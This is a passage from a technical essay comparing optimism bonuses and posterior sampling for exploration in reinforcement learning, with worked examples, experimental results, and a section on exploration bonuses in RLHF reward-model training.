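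$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}},$$

which is √H times too much. For a chain of 100 steps, that is ten times the bonus of the single reward. The agent would have to take the chain H times as often as the other action before their bonuses were equal. The remedy is to add variances from step to step and take the square root at the end.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this with H = 10, an average of 1 for the single reward and an average of 0 for the chain. Over 500 runs, the agent that added variances quickly settled on the better action, while the one that added standard deviations took much longer, even with the best bonus weight the researchers could find. The bonus may not account for all of this difference, because only the first agent also chose actions by sampling.

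SOMBRL adds a bonus at each step. Summing these bonuses is right if the errors at every step come from the same unknown, such as the friction of a floor, because they are then all in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, the agent will overvalue long routes with many small uncertainties.

### Optimism with no bonus to set

Posterior sampling avoids these sums because each model the agent draws has some estimates that are too high and others that are too low. It also needs no bonus, which *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) counts as a main advantage because the way a designer implements optimism greatly affects how an optimistic agent performs. According to the paper, a loose bound in the proof for a sampling agent does not change what the agent does.

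Sampling is still optimistic in a sense, because the reward the agent expects under the model it draws equals, on average, the most that any policy could earn in the true environment. This holds if the agent's beliefs are right, since the true environment is then, given the agent's data, like another draw from those beliefs. For the untested action, the agent draws "always 10" half the time and expects 10. Otherwise it plans to take the safe action and expects 5. The average is 7.5, which is also what someone who knew the truth could earn on average. A certainty-equivalent agent expects only 5, and an agent that acts on the most favourable model expects 10.

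This supplies the step in the regret proof that otherwise requires a bonus. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) used the connection to turn regret bounds for UCB into bounds for sampling. Osband and Van Roy then showed that in Markov decision processes, the bound for sampling is at most about twice that of any optimistic algorithm with the standard kind of proof. However, the bound for sampling holds on average over environments drawn from the agent's beliefs, while UCRL2's holds with high probability in every environment of the given size.

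A sampling agent gives up the gamble gradually. Suppose that after n tries, its estimate of the gamble's average is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10/√n. The chance that it draws a value above 5, and so gambles, is 31% after one try, 2.3% after 16 and 0.1% after 36. By contrast, an agent with a bonus of k = 2 gambles every time until the sixteenth try and then stops.

Osband and Van Roy compared the methods on a chain of N states in which only an unbroken run of moves to the right earns any reward on average. They tested chains of up to 100 states, with up to ten million episodes per trial. The learning time grew roughly as N⁵ for UCRL2 and N³ for posterior sampling, so making the chain five times as long multiplied it by about 3,000 for UCRL2 and 125 for posterior sampling. For a third method, which also used random draws but perturbed every value independently,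 it grew as N⁴. Randomness alone therefore doesn't explain posterior sampling's advantage, and it matters that the errors within a draw are consistent with one another.

The optimistic algorithm that Azar, Osband and Munos published matches the best possible rate and is easy to compute, because it adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action and never searches through a set of models. A year earlier, Osband and Van Roy had suspected that an optimistic algorithm as efficient as posterior sampling would require too much computation, because even in some simple bandits, finding the best point of an ellipse-shaped set is a hard problem. Given the later result, their argument against optimism counts against margins built separately for each state and action, and much less against optimism in general.

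### When the beliefs are poor

Optimists reply that sampling is only as good as the beliefs it draws from. Suppose the agent gives "always 10" a probability of 1%, and the untested action does always return 10. A sampling agent then takes the safe action for 99 rounds on average before first trying the other one, and loses 495 points. An optimistic agent that considers "always 10" at all plausible tries the untested action immediately. The sampling agent's delay was reasonable if the 1% was a sound judgement, but not if it was an arbitrary starting assumption.

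The agent also has to use its beliefs consistently. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) gives an example with a chain of L steps. The reward at the end is either 1 or -1, with equal probability, and is the same in every episode. Each step carries a small penalty, and the agent can leave at any point. An agent that draws one model and keeps it for the whole episode reaches the end within two episodes on average. An agent that draws a new model at every step leaves with probability one half each time, so it needs around 2^L episodes, or about a million for 20 steps. Soft Q-learning, a method from control as inference, takes just as long. The probabilities it calculates leave out the agent's uncertainty about the environment, so they aren't real beliefs about which action is best.

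Neural networks make this harder because a deep agent can't calculate its exact beliefs and usually samples from a small ensemble. In H-UCRL's pendulum tests, sampling from an ensemble failed where optimistic planning with the same kind of ensemble succeeded. That is one task, and I know of no equally direct comparison that varies only the quality of the beliefs. A poor ensemble can also mislead an optimistic planner.

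### More models, more optimism and more error

Pacchiano and colleagues split regret into two parts. The first is the best achievable return minus the return the agent predicts, and optimism makes it small or negative. The second is the predicted return minus the actual return of the agent's policy, and optimism increases it.

Their method draws several noisy versions of each estimate and uses the highest. The noise has a standard deviation of twice the margin of error. A single draw lies above the top of the margin 31% of the time, the highest of three does so 67% of the time, and the highest of ten 98% of the time. The agent is therefore more reliably optimistic with more draws, but its estimate also moves further from the data. The highest of three draws is on average 1.7 margins too high, and the highest of ten is 3.1 margins too high. (The paper gives the chance that all M draws fall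 short as at most 0.1 to the power M. This doesn't follow from its own result that one draw is high enough at least a tenth of the time, which gives 0.9 to the power M.)

For larger problems, they replaced the draws with an ensemble of neural networks. At each imagined step, the agent used the highest reward that any network predicted and the predicted next state with the highest estimated value. They found that the agent relied most on the least accurate networks, because those networks made the most extreme predictions. They then excluded any network whose predicted return was too far from the ensemble's average. The table shows how many steps the agent needed to learn to balance a pole, averaged over ten runs.

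| Limit on distance from the average | 3 networks | 5 networks | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,775 | 5,850 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,575 | 3,225 |
| 0.1 | 1,850 | 2,350 | 3,300 |

Without a limit, going from three networks to ten nearly tripled the learning time. Agents that pick a network at random usually improve with a larger ensemble, so the harm comes from always taking the most favourable prediction. With the tightest limit, the agent used all the networks about equally often, so very little optimism remained. On this easy task, the agent did best with almost no optimism. With three networks, the method also compared well with a leading agent that chose at random among seven, though Pacchiano and colleagues don't claim that it is the best method to date.

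### The weight in Optimistic World Models

Mete and colleagues used α = 0.0001 for every game and control task. They also tested other values on several control tasks, including the sparse-reward pole task, and the agent performed poorly at α = 0.1. They conclude that optimism should be mild.

The one-step formula for the fitted chance of winning the gamble suggests why. Suppose the gamble makes up 1% of the stored data, and the agent scales advantages as DreamerV3 does. With a weight of α = 0.0001, the fitted chance is just over 50%, which is nearly right, but with α = 0.1 it is 95%. An agent with the larger weight no longer explores usefully, because its model predicts that almost any action the agent rarely takes will succeed.

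Mete and colleagues also tried letting α fall over time on the pole task, but kept the constant weight for their main results. Unlike a constant, α/√t satisfies both of RBMLE's conditions, but these only concern long-run behaviour. By the earlier calculation, full RBMLE keeps taking the gamble for up to about 6tα(t) tries. With a constant α of 0.0001, that allows 60 tries in 100,000 steps, the length of an Atari100K run, and the number grows in proportion to time. With 0.0001/√t, it doesn't reach one try until about 2.8 million steps. An agent with that schedule would behave correctly in the limit but have practically no optimism during the experiment. A falling weight therefore has to start much larger, which brings back the risk of distorting the model early on, when there is the least data to counteract the bonus.

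### Letting the agent adjust the size

Researchers disagree on whether the bonus should shrink or grow over time. SOMBRL's bonus fell to zero during the tests with a real car, while HOT-GP became more optimistic as training went on. Either can be right for a given task, which is a reason to let the agent adjust the size of the bonus based on what it observes.

Mete and colleagues suggest a controller like the one in Agent57, an Atari agent from 2020. That controller treats several exploration weights as the arms of a bandit and favours those that have recently produced the highest returns. It needs no theory of how much the agent doesn't know. But until some weight has led to a reward, the controller has no basis for choosing among them, and that is when the choice matters most. Because it rates each weight by the returns that followed, a run of lucky gambles can also make a large weight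 look good for a while.

VAPOR, the method of Tarbouriech and colleagues, sets a separate amount of optimism for each action in each state. If μ is the action's estimated reward, σ is the agent's ignorance about it, and q is the probability that the policy reaches that state and takes that action, VAPOR looks for the policy with the highest total of

$$q\left(\mu + \sigma\sqrt{-2\log q}\right).$$

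The bonus is larger for actions the policy seldom takes, and it is zero for an action the policy always takes or wherever σ is zero. In the three-action example, σ is 10 for the untested action and zero for the other two, whose odds the agent knows. The best policy tries the untested action with probability 44%, takes the safe action otherwise, and never gambles. After one try, σ falls to zero and the agent takes the better action. This method doesn't require anyone to choose k, but it does require a trustworthy σ.

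### A bonus that changes nothing

A bonus can also have no effect at any size. Developers often train language models on human preferences. A reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and the language model learns to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. The language model mostly samples answers to which it already assigns high probability, so it may never produce a better but unusual one.

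Several groups therefore added an optimism term to the training of the reward model. If L(r) measures how badly rewards r fit the comparisons, the new objective is to minimise

$$L(r) - \kappa\,\max_{\pi}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right\},$$

where β is the penalty for departing from the reference model π_ref, and κ sets the degree of optimism. This has the same form as RBMLE. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that it leads to the same set of policies as training without the bonus, whatever the value of κ.

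The reason is that comparisons only reveal differences in reward. Suppose two answers to a question have rewards of 2 and 1. If the reward model raises them to 7 and 6, it fits the comparisons exactly as well as before, and the best achievable return goes up by 5. The language model doesn't change, because the best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

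and adding 5 to every reward cancels out. The reward model can therefore increase the optimism term as much as it likes without favouring any answer over another.

The proof depends on leaving the overall level of the rewards unconstrained. If the designer requires the reference model's usual answers to have an average reward of zero, the reward model can't raise all rewards together. It can increase the best achievable return only by scoring some answers higher relative to the usual ones, which does encourage exploration.

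Other measures of distance from the reference model can make matters worse. Li and colleagues show that, for a family of these measures, the bonus most strongly favours answers the reference model already gives often, which is the opposite of what an exploration bonus is for. Their own bonus includes a correction that favours answers the reference model rarely gives. In their tests, training with this bonus generally did better than the same training without one, and the best version also beat several earlier bonuses. But rarity is only a rough sign that an answer is unexplored. A language model may also seldom give an answer because it is plainly bad, and this bonus treats the two cases alike.
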